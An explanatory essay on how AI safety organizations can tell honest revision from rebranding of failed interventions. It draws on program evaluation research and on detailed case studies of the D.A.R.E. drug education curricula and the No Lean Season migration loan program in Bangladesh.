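# How AI safety organizations can learn from failed interventions instead of renaming them

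## What a failed intervention is, and how renaming can hide one

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Much of the work that AI companies, independent research groups and government institutes do in this field consists of interventions. An intervention is anything people do to reduce a risk or solve a problem, such as a program, a training method, a policy, a team or a safeguard. One example is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. Such a framework usually sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards.

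An intervention has failed when a fair test shows that it did not have the effect its backers claimed. Organizations do not always say so. A company may disband the team, rewrite the policy or rename the method, and any of these can be a reasonable response. The response becomes rebranding when the organization continues or replaces the intervention under a new name or form without stating what the old one failed to do. The people who take over the work then do not learn from the failure.

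Schools, charities and government agencies faced this problem long before AI companies did. In *Reforming Again, Again, and Again*, Cuban (2021) examines school reforms that fail and return, beginning with determined efforts to make lessons student-centered, which did not end teaching from the front of the class. Cuban sees current arguments over school policy as centered on why past reforms failed and why they come back. Evaluators of social programs have asked the same questions about job training, prisons and housing, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

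### Four things that people call failure

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a cough. If a virus is the cause, the drug cannot help even if the patient takes every dose. This is a theory failure, because the idea was wrong. If bacteria are the cause but the patient doesn't take the pills, this is an implementation failure, and the idea may still be sound. If the patient takes the pills and the cough fades after ten days, as coughs often do, the result is uninformative, because one patient is too small a test to tell success from failure. If the patient breaks out in a rash from the drug, the treatment has done harm.

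The American sociologist Peter Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, describes a housing experiment that failed because the theory behind it was wrong. The experiment offered poor households a rent subsidy if they moved into housing that met a certain standard, but few moved. The designers had left out the cost of moving, which for many households used up most or all of the gain, and the households thought the technical standards were irrelevant. Better administration would not have fixed these problems.

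Payments to released prisoners went wrong in a different way. In a randomized experiment in Baltimore, researchers paid former prisoners a minimal income for three months, and re-arrests fell by 8 percent. State employment agencies in Texas and Georgia then ran the scheme on a larger scale but paid only people who were out of work, as with ordinary unemployment benefit. This gave recipients a reason not to take a job, so they stayed unemployed for longer, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared.

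Rossi warns that poor design and poor delivery are hard to tell apart in practice, because nobody can identify a pure case of bad delivery unless someone has delivered the program correctly. Baltimore provided that comparison. Without one, no result can refute the claim that a program "was never properly tried," and that claim is a convenient reason to relaunch the same idea under another name.

Harm is the easiest of the four to overlook because detecting it takes a comparison group. One popular American program took young people at risk of offending to visit prisons, to deter them from crime. Advocates said it needed no rigorous evaluation. Nine randomized experiments later showed higher delinquency among the participants, according to the Center for Global Development's *When Will We Ever Learn?*. A comparison group can also show that an apparent failure helped. In an example from the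 same work, disadvantaged teenagers in a summer training program lost half a grade in reading ability, but similar teenagers outside the program lost a full grade.

### Rossi's Iron Law and the evidence for it

Rossi's Iron Law of Evaluation is that the expected net impact of any large social program is zero. Net impact is the difference between what happened to the participants and what would have happened to them without the program. A companion rule, the Stainless Steel Law, is that the better an evaluation is designed, the more likely it is to find zero. People who join a program are often people who would have improved anyway, or whom the administrators picked for their prospects. Evaluators using a weak design credit the program with these people's progress, while random assignment removes their advantage.

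Rossi did not mean the law to be rigid and listed exceptions, including old-age pensions, Medicare and a review of psychotherapy that found an average gain of a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) admitted basing the laws on an impression from reading many evaluations, without a systematic count. Rossi wrote that the laws could not be taken seriously as first stated, though perhaps most credible evaluations still found little or no effect.

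Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) made a systematic count for one field, education, in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*. They gathered 141 randomized trials of ways to raise school achievement, involving 1.2 million pupils. Two funders, one British and one American, had paid for the trials. Both chose interventions they thought promising, made evaluators state their measures and analyses in advance, and published every result, so unwelcome results could not go unreported. Both also compared each intervention with a baseline, meaning an active alternative that was simpler or already in use.

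The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. Inglis translates this into a 51.7% chance that a random pupil from the intervention group would outscore a random pupil from the control group, where 50% would mean no difference. An earlier synthesis of over 800 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of other studies, had put the typical effect at 0.40.

The Iron Law is literally false here, because the average is reliably above zero (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.08). It is still a good guide to what to expect before a test, and the gap between 0.40 and 0.06 is about what the Stainless Steel Law predicts. But the trials cover schooling in two countries, and nobody has made a comparable count for AI safety.

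Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also compared how well each trial's data fitted two hypotheses, one of no effect and one of a plausible positive effect. They classed a trial as uninformative if neither hypothesis fitted at least three times better than the other. They found that 40% of the trials were uninformative, 38% supported no effect and 23% supported a positive effect (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The 38% come close to what researchers call a null result, in which a test sensitive enough to detect the expected effect finds none. An uninformative trial might estimate the effect at zero, plus or minus a quarter of a standard deviation, which is consistent with a useful, useless or harmful program.

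The effects may have been small because the basic research was unreliable, because people translated sound research into poor programs, or because they carried the programs out badly. Or the programs may have worked a little, but the trials were too noisy to show it, because the average trial had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis do not choose between these explanations. Each calls for a different remedy, and an organization that drops a disappointing program and starts another never finds out which remedy it needed.

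### Why an organization may prefer not to know

In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) traced much of the difficulty to how politicians and officials sell reforms. They present a specific reform as certain to succeed, so an honest evaluation can only hurt them. Campbell called them trapped administrators. "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance," he wrote, and he offered them mock advice on getting a favorable result. They could collect testimonials from grateful clients. They could also count only the people who finished a training course as trained and compare them with the dropouts. This would favor the course whatever it was worth, because people who finish tend to be more determined and have more stable families.

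The experimental administrator instead insists that the problem is serious, proposes to try Policy A for five years, and promises to move to Policy B if nothing has improved. The failure of Policy A is then no disgrace, because the job was to keep working on the problem until something helped. Campbell also wanted to stop research that evaluates individual administrators instead of policies, because he expected officials who feel threatened to sabotage the measurements.

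People can report misleading successes in good faith. After a record number of road deaths in 1955, Connecticut's governor, Abraham Ribicoff, cracked down on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and Ribicoff announced that the program had saved 40 lives. Campbell looked at a longer series of years, in which deaths had jumped up and down before the crackdown and fell steadily after it. The year after a record high will usually be lower whatever anyone does, so at least part of the drop was a return to normal, though Campbell still judged that the crackdown had done some good. Similarly, when an organization relaunches a program after a bad year, the relaunch will tend to look like an improvement even if only the name has changed.

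Campbell's remedy depends on whether an official who admits doubt can still raise money, and *It pays to be ignorant*, by the economist Lant Pritchett (2002), suggests this may be hard. In Pritchett's model, a program's advocates need political support for its budget. A credible estimate of the program's effect can lose them that support, so they invest less in finding out than would be good for the public. Committed supporters will back a program with a small benefit, but the wider public, which has to pay for it, wants a larger one. An advocate who suspects that the true effect lies between those two thresholds does better to spend money on promotion than on a trial. Such an advocate stays ignorant deliberately, but doesn't have to lie and may be right that the program does some good.

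Governments do sometimes commission demanding trials of their own policies. *Policy Evaluation in Polarized Polities* (2023) explains this by a "credibility premium": a trial by outsiders can persuade opponents and help a reform survive a change of government. Using data on development trials since 1996, the paper finds that they are more common in politically polarized countries. In Liberia, the education ministry commissioned a last-minute trial of its disputed plan to hand public primary schools to private operators. The next government was skeptical at first but kept the main idea. This limits Pritchett's conclusion, but in both accounts the people in charge choose a test for its effect on their support, so they have little reason to test a program they privately expect to fail.

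### How organizations learn the wrong lesson

Even an organization that tests honestly may draw a narrow conclusion from the result. The organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct their actions but keep the same assumptions, from double-loop learning, in which they question the assumptions. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982), Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees, whether or not 68 is the right setting. Argyris thought most learning in organizations was single-loop.

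Suppose a company's filter for dangerous requests lets too many through. Engineers who respond by tightening the filter each time are doing single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether any filter could stop a determined user, and the answer might end the project. Single-loop learning is often enough, and an organization that reopened every assumption after each setback would get little done. But single-loop learning doesn't help when the theory behind the filter has failed, because a fourth version under a new name would repeat the same mistake.

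Some organizations fail even at single-loop learning. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organizations turn experience into routines, judging outcomes against targets. When a target is vague, almost any outcome can count as success, and the organization may adopt a routine that had nothing to do with the outcome, which is called superstitious learning. Argyris and Schön give the example of managers who credit a new policy with a rise in profits that came from a better market. A related danger is the competency trap, in which early success with a method keeps an organization using it after it has stopped being the best one.

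An organization can guard against vague targets by setting a success criterion, the measured result that would count as the intervention working, before it starts. Medical researchers do this by naming a primary outcome, the one measure by which they will judge a trial. Pre-registration is a dated record, public or sealed, of the question, the measure and the analysis, made before researchers see the data. Some of the clearest evidence of what it changes comes from heart-disease trials. A postmortem is a written account, after a failure, of what happened, why, and what the organization will change. A failure record is a running list of the interventions an organization has tried, with their criteria, their results and the reasons for dropping or changing them. Without such a list, lessons are lost when the people who remember them leave, and researchers have used statistics to estimate how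 quickly organizations lose what they have learned.

### Telling revision from rebranding

Four questions separate an honest revision from a rebranding.

1. What did the old version claim? If nobody ever stated a success criterion, nobody can show that the intervention met it or missed it, and the successor is likely to inherit the same vagueness.
2. What did the evidence show? A null result, an uninformative result and evidence of harm are different findings, and "we learned a lot" is not a finding.
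3. What changed in substance? The change should fit the kind of failure. Better delivery cannot repair a wrong theory, and a new theory is wasted on a program that nobody delivered.
4. What result would count against the new version? If its backers cannot name one, they have put themselves in the position of Campbell's trapped administrator.

A company might remove a capability threshold from its safety framework and replace it with a general commitment to careful review. It might have a good reason, such as tests that could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. If the company explains this and states what finding would show the review to be inadequate, it has revised its policy. But if it only describes the new framework as more flexible, readers cannot know whether the old threshold was unworkable or just inconvenient.

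Asking these questions often gives only a partial answer. Rossi remarks that amateurs designed the federal job-training program CETA, and that amateurs also designed its successor, the JTPA, and handed it to the same government department. His remark bears on the third question and raises a suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the lawmakers behind the JTPA had acknowledged what CETA failed to do.

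A new name or a reorganization does not by itself show that an organization is hiding a failure. Mexico's cash-transfer program Progresa had no failure to hide when it was renamed. It did well in a randomized trial in the 1990s, and the Center for Global Development notes that an incoming opposition government kept the program, expanded it and renamed it Oportunidades. Teams also merge because a budget shrinks or a manager leaves, and an organization can hide a failure without changing its name.

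## D.A.R.E.: three curricula under one name

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., is an American program in which police officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs. It began in 1983, and D.A.R.E. America, the nonprofit that runs it, has since introduced two new curricula under the same name, one on trial from 2001 and one nationwide from 2009. The original lessons had no lasting effect on drug use, and students who took the 2001 lessons drank and smoked more than students who did not take them. The evidence on the current lessons is too weak to show whether they work.

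### The original lessons

The Los Angeles police and the city's school district created D.A.R.E. to keep children off drugs and to improve relations between the police and the public. Once a week for 17 weeks, an officer with 80 hours of training taught a class of fifth or sixth graders (about 10 to 12 years old). The lessons covered the harm drugs do, ways to refuse them, self-esteem and stress. The theory was that children start using drugs under social pressure, so children who have practiced resisting it will use fewer drugs. Congress mentioned D.A.R.E. by name in a 1986 law that paid for drug education, and by 1994 the program had reached all 50 states.

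In 1991 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department, hired the Research Triangle Institute to analyze the existing studies of D.A.R.E. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), D.A.R.E. told its state coordinators that the work would "give us ammunition to respond to critics." When the researchers presented poor preliminary results in 1993, D.A.R.E. publicly attacked the study and lobbied the NIJ to quash it. The NIJ declined to endorse the report, but said it was following its peer reviewers and had not given in to pressure.

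*A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations* (Ennett, Tobler and colleagues, 1994), published in a medical journal, pooled eight rigorous evaluations of the program's short-term effects. It measured the difference between D.A.R.E. pupils and comparison pupils in standard deviations. For drug use, this effect size ranged from 0.00 to 0.11 and averaged 0.06. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis later found the same average across education trials. Ennett and colleagues also found that programs with interactive teaching did substantially better than D.A.R.E., which gave D.A.R.E.'s organizers a specific clue about what to change.

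Ten years later, *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) put the effect at 0.023, less than half the earlier figure. The 95% confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.08, includes zero, so the result is null, but it is narrow enough to make any effect larger than 0.08 unlikely.

Longer studies tested whether a benefit appeared later, when more of the children were old enough to be offered drugs. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's online database of program evaluations, describes two of them. In 18 pairs of Illinois schools, D.A.R.E. pupils were half as likely as the others to have increased their smoking by the end of the course, but the advantage wore off after a year. In Lexington, Kentucky, researchers randomly assigned 23 of 31 elementary schools to D.A.R.E. and found no difference in smoking, drinking or marijuana use five years later. *Project DARE* (1999)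 traced 1,002 people to age 20, ten years after the program. Those who had taken D.A.R.E. did no better on any measure.

The comparison pupils in Lexington and in the ten-year study had taken other drug lessons, so these results show only that D.A.R.E. did no better than those lessons, not that it had no effect. CrimeSolutions rates the original curriculum "No Effects."

### Take Charge of Your Life

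In 2000 the US Department of Education restricted its drug education money to programs with evidence behind them, and D.A.R.E. did not qualify. In February 2001 D.A.R.E. announced a new curriculum for older students and a five-year study to test it (Education Week, 2001). The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, paid for both. Its first grant, $13.7 million, went to the University of Akron, and the total came to more than $16 million.

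The new course, Take Charge of Your Life, had ten lessons in seventh grade and seven more in ninth grade. Officers led discussions and role-play instead of lecturing. The lessons also tried to correct the belief that most teenagers use drugs. Zili Sloboda's team at Akron both designed and evaluated the curriculum. This arrangement usually favors the program, but the team reported that the curriculum had done harm.

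*The Adolescent Substance Abuse Prevention Study* (Sloboda, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) reported the trial's results. The researchers randomly assigned 83 school clusters, each a high school and its feeder middle schools, in six cities from Newark to Los Angeles. The 42 control clusters carried on as before, some with the old D.A.R.E. and some with none. The study enrolled 19,529 seventh graders and surveyed them seven times, up to eleventh grade.

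The first results arrived in October 2002 and looked good. *Researchers See Promising Signs In DARE's New Drug Ed. Program* (Bowman, 2002) reports that students on the new course scored 6 percent higher on decision-making and 5 percent higher on refusing drugs. Glenn Levant, then president of D.A.R.E. America, told American City & County that the curriculum would go to communities nationwide in September 2003. Outside experts advised waiting, since the gains were small and nobody knew whether they would reduce drug use when the students were older. A D.A.R.E. official replied that the organization could not "wait the full five years to fully implement this program."

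By eleventh grade, significantly more Take Charge students than control students had drunk alcohol or smoked in the past month, and the Take Charge students also reported more binge drinking. CrimeSolutions' *Taking Charge of Your Life* reports that the increase in drinking was slight and appeared among students who had not been using alcohol, tobacco or drugs when the study began. Among students who already used marijuana in seventh grade, fewer Take Charge students than control students were using it in eleventh grade, but the course had no overall effect on marijuana use.

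The early gains were in skills and beliefs, which the theory treated as steps toward less drug use. The students learned to refuse drugs and then drank more, so the theory was wrong about at least one of those steps. Poor delivery may have played a part, since *A New D.A.R.E. Curriculum Gets Mixed Reviews* (Nakashian, 2010) reports that officers covered only 73 percent of the content on average. But this is a weak excuse, because teaching three quarters of a useful course should produce a smaller benefit, and it is hard to see why it would cause harm.

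D.A.R.E. dropped the curriculum, but later accounts softened the reason. In *UA Receives Its Largest-Ever Grant*, a short history published by the university, Nussen leads with a fall in marijuana use and says the course was dropped because smoking and drinking did not show "similar decreases." Both had risen. Frank Pegueros, a later president of D.A.R.E. America, told the trade newsletter ADAW in 2017 that the outcomes had been positive for four years and had faded by the seventh. The published study lasted five years and ended with more drinking and smoking. Readers of either account would not learn the trial's most useful finding, that a well-meant drug course can do harm.

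### keepin' it REAL

In 2009 D.A.R.E. America licensed its third curriculum, keepin' it REAL, from Pennsylvania State University, where the communication researchers Michael Hecht and Michelle Miller-Day had developed it from some 300 interviews with young people. REAL stands for refuse, explain, avoid and leave, four ways of turning down an offer. An officer speaks for about eight minutes of a 45-minute lesson, and the students spend the rest working in groups.

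The course had better evidence than either of its predecessors had at their launch. In its largest trial, published in 2003, about 6,000 middle school students answered questionnaires over two years. Those who had taken the course reported using less alcohol and marijuana 14 months afterward. The developers ran this trial themselves. It tested three versions of the course, and a later analysis found significant effects for the Mexican American and multicultural versions but none for the version aimed at Black and white students.

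D.A.R.E. then made two changes to the course tested in the trial. Police officers replaced the teachers, and around 2012 D.A.R.E. introduced a version for elementary schools, which it had worked on with the developers. Most D.A.R.E. teaching happens at that age; in Virginia, for example, 77% of the programs in 2017 were in elementary schools. But the evidence for teaching the course to younger children was poor. *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program* (Gusmoes, Garcia-Cerde and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only randomized trial of an earlier fifth-grade version found that substance use increased, and that the developers had recommended continuing the course only in seventh grade.

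Virginia's legislature asked for an assessment of D.A.R.E. in 2017. *Effectiveness of the Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.) Program* (2018), by the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services, cites a review by Caputi and McLellan, who judged the evidence for D.A.R.E.'s version weak and doubted that it suited nationwide use. The developers disputed their argument. The department noted that nobody had tested either D.A.R.E. version in a randomized trial. The same year, ADAW reported Hecht as saying that three randomized trials supported the new D.A.R.E., although the studies listed under the article had tested the course without police officers. Because D.A.R.E. had kept its own name and taken on another program's reputation, readers could easily assume that the other program's evidence applied to D.A.R.E.'s version.

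In 2017 CrimeSolutions rated the original keepin' it REAL "Promising" based on the 2003 trial, but it now classes the three studies it reviewed as inconclusive.

The closest thing to a randomized test of D.A.R.E.'s own version comes from Brazil, where military police teach a Portuguese translation. *Effectiveness of a school-based substance use prevention program taught by police officers* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials run in São Paulo in 2019, with 4,030 fifth and seventh graders in 30 public schools. Nine months after the first survey, students who had taken the course were no less likely to use drugs than those who had not. Some secondary results were worse. For example, the seventh-grade course seemed to make students more likely to say they would smoke in future. To check whether poor teaching was to blame, Gusmoes and colleagues compared classes that received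 at least 80% of the planned activities with classes that received less, and found no difference in drug use. However, the officers themselves had reported how much of the course they taught, and nobody had adapted the lessons to Brazil. The trials are evidence against the course, but they don't show that it fails in American schools.

D.A.R.E. America commissioned its own evaluation in 2018 from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro and the firm Prevention Strategies. The researchers recruited 12 comparison schools, but the pandemic closed schools and too few comparison students remained in the study. In *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023) replaced the comparison students with computer-generated ones, called "virtual controls." This was the first study planned in advance to use the method.

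1. The researchers pooled surveys from 25 earlier studies and modeled how young people's attitudes to drugs change with age. Attitudes usually become more favorable to drug use through adolescence.
2. They scored each D.A.R.E. student's attitudes before the course and found where that score ranked among students of the same age.
3. They gave each student an imaginary twin who kept the same rank as the months passed, and read off the twin's later attitude scores.
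4. They converted the twin's scores into a probability of drinking or vaping, using a formula they had fitted to the D.A.R.E. students' answers before the course.

At the follow-up a year after the first survey, 1.77% of the D.A.R.E. students had drunk alcohol in the past month, against a predicted 9.67% for the twins. For vaping, the figures were 0.67% and 1.34%. The large gap in drinking comes almost entirely from a predicted rise among the twins, who were not real students. The D.A.R.E. students' own rate had hardly changed from the 1.65% they reported at the start.

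The evidence for this prediction is weak. In the pooled surveys, the correlation between attitudes and drinking was −0.52, where −1 would mean that attitudes predicted drinking perfectly and 0 that they did not predict it at all. Among the D.A.R.E. fifth graders it was only −0.15. Many of these children spent the year learning online at home, where they may have had fewer chances to drink than the students in the earlier studies. Only 24.3% of the 6,122 students who took the first survey completed a usable follow-up. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge the extreme dropout and the very low rates of drug use, and suggest following students for longer.

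D.A.R.E. America was less cautious in *An Evaluation of the “D.A.R.E.: keepin’ it REAL” Elementary School Program* (2022), a summary of the first year's results that credits the program with a long-term reduction in smoking. Hansen and colleagues later found too few smokers to estimate any effect. The summary also describes the program as "entirely successful in preventing marijuana use," because no student used marijuana before or just after the course. That result doesn't show that the program prevented any use, since the students might not have used marijuana without it.

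### Why school districts kept the program

Many districts kept D.A.R.E. after hearing about the evaluations. In *Good Reasons for Ignoring Good Evaluation*, Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss (2005) asked officials why. Some valued the relationship the lessons built between children, families and the police. Others had never expected much from any drug course, so a null result did not disappoint them. Still others thought the researchers had tested an old version of the program.

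The first reason has merit. Better relations with the police were an aim of the program from the start, and the studies of drug use did not measure them. According to the Birkeland study, communities got real benefits even though D.A.R.E. "does not do what it is marketed to do." But a district that keeps the program for police relations should judge it on those, and should ask whether a cheaper kind of visit would work as well. Otherwise the goal shifts to whatever the program has not yet failed at, which is the danger Levitt and March saw in vague targets.

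Low expectations are reasonable too, since most school programs have small effects, but they don't explain why a district would choose D.A.R.E. over the interactive courses that had done better.

### How a new version outruns its evaluation

The complaint about old versions is often accurate, and CrimeSolutions warns that its rating of D.A.R.E. concerns lessons that schools no longer use. But the same complaint will apply to almost any study of the program's effect on drug use. Children take the course at 10 or 11 and few of them drink or smoke until years later, so a fair test takes about five years. By Bowman's count, D.A.R.E. revised its curriculum nine times in its first 19 years, or about once every two years. Researchers who start testing one version will usually publish after two more have replaced it.

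The larger changes followed the same pattern.

| Curriculum | Introduced | Major results on drug use | Situation when the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lessons | 1983 | 1994, Ennett and colleagues | Taught in all 50 states |
| Take Charge of Your Life | 2001, on trial | 2009, Sloboda and colleagues | D.A.R.E. adopting keepin' it REAL |
| keepin' it REAL, elementary | 2012–13 | 2023, Hansen and colleagues | Standard elementary course for about ten years |

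This can happen without bad faith, because an organization that keeps improving its lessons can always answer a bad result by pointing to a newer version. That is a good answer if the revision removed the likely cause of the failure, since the old result is then weak evidence about the new version. Otherwise, the old result is still the best available forecast. The 1994 and 2004 analyses pooled studies from different years and places and found an average effect near zero, so the sensible forecast for another small revision was also near zero.

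In 2002, D.A.R.E. believed that its new course was better than the old one and that each year of delay would leave children with lessons that did not work. That is a good reason not to wait only if the new course does no harm, and the trial showed that it did. D.A.R.E. could have limited the damage by introducing the lessons in stages and choosing at random which districts went first, which would also have given it a comparison group wherever it expanded. AI companies face the same problem on a shorter cycle. A company that replaces its models every few months can nearly always object that a published test of its safeguards concerns an old model.

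### Revision or rebranding

D.A.R.E.'s record is mixed on the four questions that separate an honest revision from a rebranding. The original program had a clear aim, "to keep kids off drugs," so researchers could show that it had failed. D.A.R.E. fought that evidence in the 1990s and left the old lessons in use until 2009, fifteen years after Ennett and colleagues published their analysis.

But D.A.R.E. did eventually admit the failure, which few organizations do. In Scientific American's *The New D.A.R.E. Program*, Pegueros recalled officers asking whether they had been doing it wrong for 15 years, and answered, "Evidently, we were." Richard Clayton, a critic who had led the five-year study in Lexington, joined D.A.R.E.'s board and chaired its scientific advisory council. Steven West, who had published the 2004 analysis with O'Neal, said D.A.R.E. was now "going the right route." D.A.R.E.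 could have closed its program, as the charity behind the anti-poverty program No Lean Season later did, but West and Clayton both thought D.A.R.E.'s network of schools and police stations was worth saving.

The new teaching method also fit the evidence, since Ennett and colleagues had found that interactive courses worked better than D.A.R.E. But police officers still taught the course, and the pupils were still young. Either could partly explain why earlier versions failed, and no U.S. trial of D.A.R.E. has separated the effects of these two factors from the effect of the lessons.

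It is hard to say what result D.A.R.E. would accept as a failure of the current lessons. Pegueros told ADAW that it is "virtually impossible" to show good outcomes from an elementary school program, because so few children of that age use drugs. He had a point, but if D.A.R.E. uses low drug use to excuse a null result, it cannot also count the absence of marijuana use among fifth graders as a success. A fair test would randomly assign American schools to the officer-taught lessons or to another drug course and follow the pupils to about 16, as the Akron team did. More than 1.2 million American students take D.A.R.E. courses, so finding enough of them should not be difficult.

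## No Lean Season: a charity that closed its own program

No Lean Season lent poor households in northern Bangladesh the bus fare to look for work elsewhere during the hungry months before the rice harvest. Evidence Action, a charity that expands programs that have done well in small trials, closed it in June 2019. By then a large trial had found that the loans did not lead more people to travel for work, and the charity had stopped working with its local partner. The trial took place in the first year Evidence Action offered the loans widely, whereas D.A.R.E. was teaching in all 50 states before the main studies of it appeared.

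### The loans and the early trials

In the Rangpur region, farmhands find little work between planting and the November–December harvest, and food prices rise as stocks run down. A third or more of landless households already send someone, usually a man, to work in a city or another farming district for two or three months. Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak, an economist at Yale, thought many other households would gain from doing the same but could not pay for the journey. No Lean Season offered them an interest-free loan of roughly $20.

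The first trial, in 2008, offered a smaller subsidy of $8.50 to 1,292 households. *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a third of households normally sent a migrant, and that the offer raised this share by 22 percentage points. Households that used the money to travel spent 30% more and ate about 500 more calories per person per day in the lean season. Three years later, households offered the one-time subsidy were still migrating more often than the others.

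A second trial, in 2014, covered 5,764 households and varied how many in each village received an offer. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that migration rose by 25 percentage points where 14% of eligible households got an offer and by 40 points where 70% did. People seemed more willing to go when their neighbors went too, which was encouraging for a program that planned to make the offer to everyone.

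A trial in 2013 failed to raise migration, and one possible reason was that year's political violence and strikes. The researchers expected such disruption about one year in ten. They never published the trial.

### Why Evidence Action tested again

A charity gets its money from donors rather than from the people it serves. Karen Levy of Evidence Action argued that this lets a charity that is good at raising money keep an ineffective program going for years. NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019) describes Evidence Action's vow to test its programs at every stage of growth. If a program had no impact, Levy said, "then we'll shut it down."

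Evidence Action also had a reason to doubt that the early results would hold at a larger scale. If tens of thousands of farmhands arrived in the cities at once, they might push down wages or fill all the available jobs, and a small trial could not detect this. The Global Innovation Fund, an outside funder, agreed to pay for a trial of the expanded program.

The vow left open how small an effect would count as failure. The trial's public registry entry, *No Lean Season 2017 Evaluation* (Bryan 2018), dates from January 2018, months after the loan offers began and the same month as the first survey of results. It lists six primary outcomes, including migration, income and calories, but no effect size below which the charity would close the program.

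By then Evidence Action had a lot to lose. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a short list to donors, had named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities in November 2017. It estimated that the program did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. NPR reported that Evidence Action had also raised $11 million for the expansion.

### The 2017 trial

The program offered loans to 16,268 households in 2016 and 158,155 in 2017, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. A local microfinance organization found the eligible households and made the loans.

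The researchers randomly chose 40 of the lender's branch offices to offer loans and compared them with branches that offered none. Within each chosen branch's territory, they marked off an area and had the lender make offers in every village there except one near the middle, to test whether heavy migration nearby helped or hurt people who had received no offer. Separate survey teams then questioned about 4,500 households.

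In villages far from any loans, about 32% of households sent a migrant. The loan offer raised that share by 0.9 percentage points (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018, *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*), with a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to +8. Even the top of that range is far below the 22-point increase in the first trial. Income was slightly lower in the villages with loans, but the difference was within the margin of error, and calories and food spending did not clearly change. This is a null result, though it does not rule out a small benefit.

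### Targeting, delivery or saturation

In the same document, Bryan and colleagues listed possible explanations. They labeled them all post hoc, meaning formed after seeing the results, and called the supporting evidence weak.

They came to favor mistargeting as the explanation. The lender expected to find 72,000 eligible households and set its staff a target of 40,000 loans, enough for both the households that migrate every year and those that would go only with a loan. The staff then found 150,000 eligible households, but local regulations kept the target at 40,000. The loans now covered only 27% of eligible households, less than the roughly one third that migrate every year without help. Loan officers with a target to meet will find it easiest to lend to people who already plan to leave, so the regular migrants could have used up all the money before anyone else had made plans.

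Problems with delivery or saturation may also explain the failure. Some borrowers may have taken the loan and reported a journey they never made, and severe flooding delayed loans in some places. So many migrants may also have traveled at once that they crowded each other out. At first, the data gave some support to this explanation, because migration seemed lower in villages near those with loans. If bad years explain the failures of both 2013 and 2017, they come much more often than one year in ten.

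Evidence Action tested the targeting explanation by running the program again in 2018, with another trial. The lender dropped its loan targets, and officers were now supposed to look for people who would not otherwise migrate. The lender made nearly 90,000 loans, more than twice as many as before. The offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the two districts where the early trials had taken place, but had no effect in the six districts added later.

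| Lean season | Households assigned an offer | Migration without an offer | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | 36% | +22 points |
| 2014 | 5,764 | 34% | +25 or +40 points, depending on how many neighbors had offers |
| 2017 | 158,155 | 40% (original districts) | +4 points in the original districts, not statistically significant |
| 2018 | 143,721 | 39% (original districts) | +12 points in the original districts, none in the new ones |

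Better delivery therefore recovered about half of the early effect at most, and only in some places. Mitchell and colleagues argue that loan officers still favored regular migrants in 2018 because officers who made too few loans were likely to lose their jobs. Only about half of the eligible households remembered receiving an offer, and households that had migrated before were the most likely to remember. This fits their argument, but people planning a journey may also be better at remembering an offer to pay for it. The researchers could not check these memories against the lender's records. They found no sign of saturation, since migration in the villages near the loans was, if anything, slightly higher. They could not explain why the loans failed in the new districts, where households looked much like those in the old ones. Their paper was marked preliminary in 2023, and Mitchell still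 lists it as a working paper.

The lender's records show that 42% of eligible households migrated with a loan in 2008 and 41% in 2018, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that the program worked as well as ever. Only data from villages without loans showed that most of these people would have migrated anyway.

### From the result to the closure

In July 2018 Evidence Action began discussing the preliminary results with GiveWell. In November it stopped raising money for the program, and the two organizations agreed that No Lean Season should no longer be a GiveWell top charity. GiveWell had expected the expanded program to produce 80% of the extra migration seen in the best group of the 2014 trial. It lowered that figure to 40%, which halved its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness. No Lean Season still had more than two years' worth of funds, and Evidence Action used some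 of them for the 2018 loans and trial.

In February 2019, Evidence Action's staff reported hearing from the program's local partner that its government approval for the program might be improper and that an official had asked for a bribe. The charity ended the contract and hired a law firm to investigate. The firm could not corroborate any bribe, and the partner cooperated only in part. It did find that an Evidence Action employee had made a payment of about $400 against the charity's own rules. Anonymous commenters under GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* disputed this account, writing that the partner had refused to pay a bribe and that Evidence Action had dropped it within days, before any proper investigation. The published findings do not settle which account is right.

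Evidence Action announced the closure in June, citing the 2017 result and the loss of the partner. Finding a new partner and rebuilding might take one or two years, and the charity thought it could do more good elsewhere. It wrote in *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* that it was "not saying that seasonal migration subsidies do not work."

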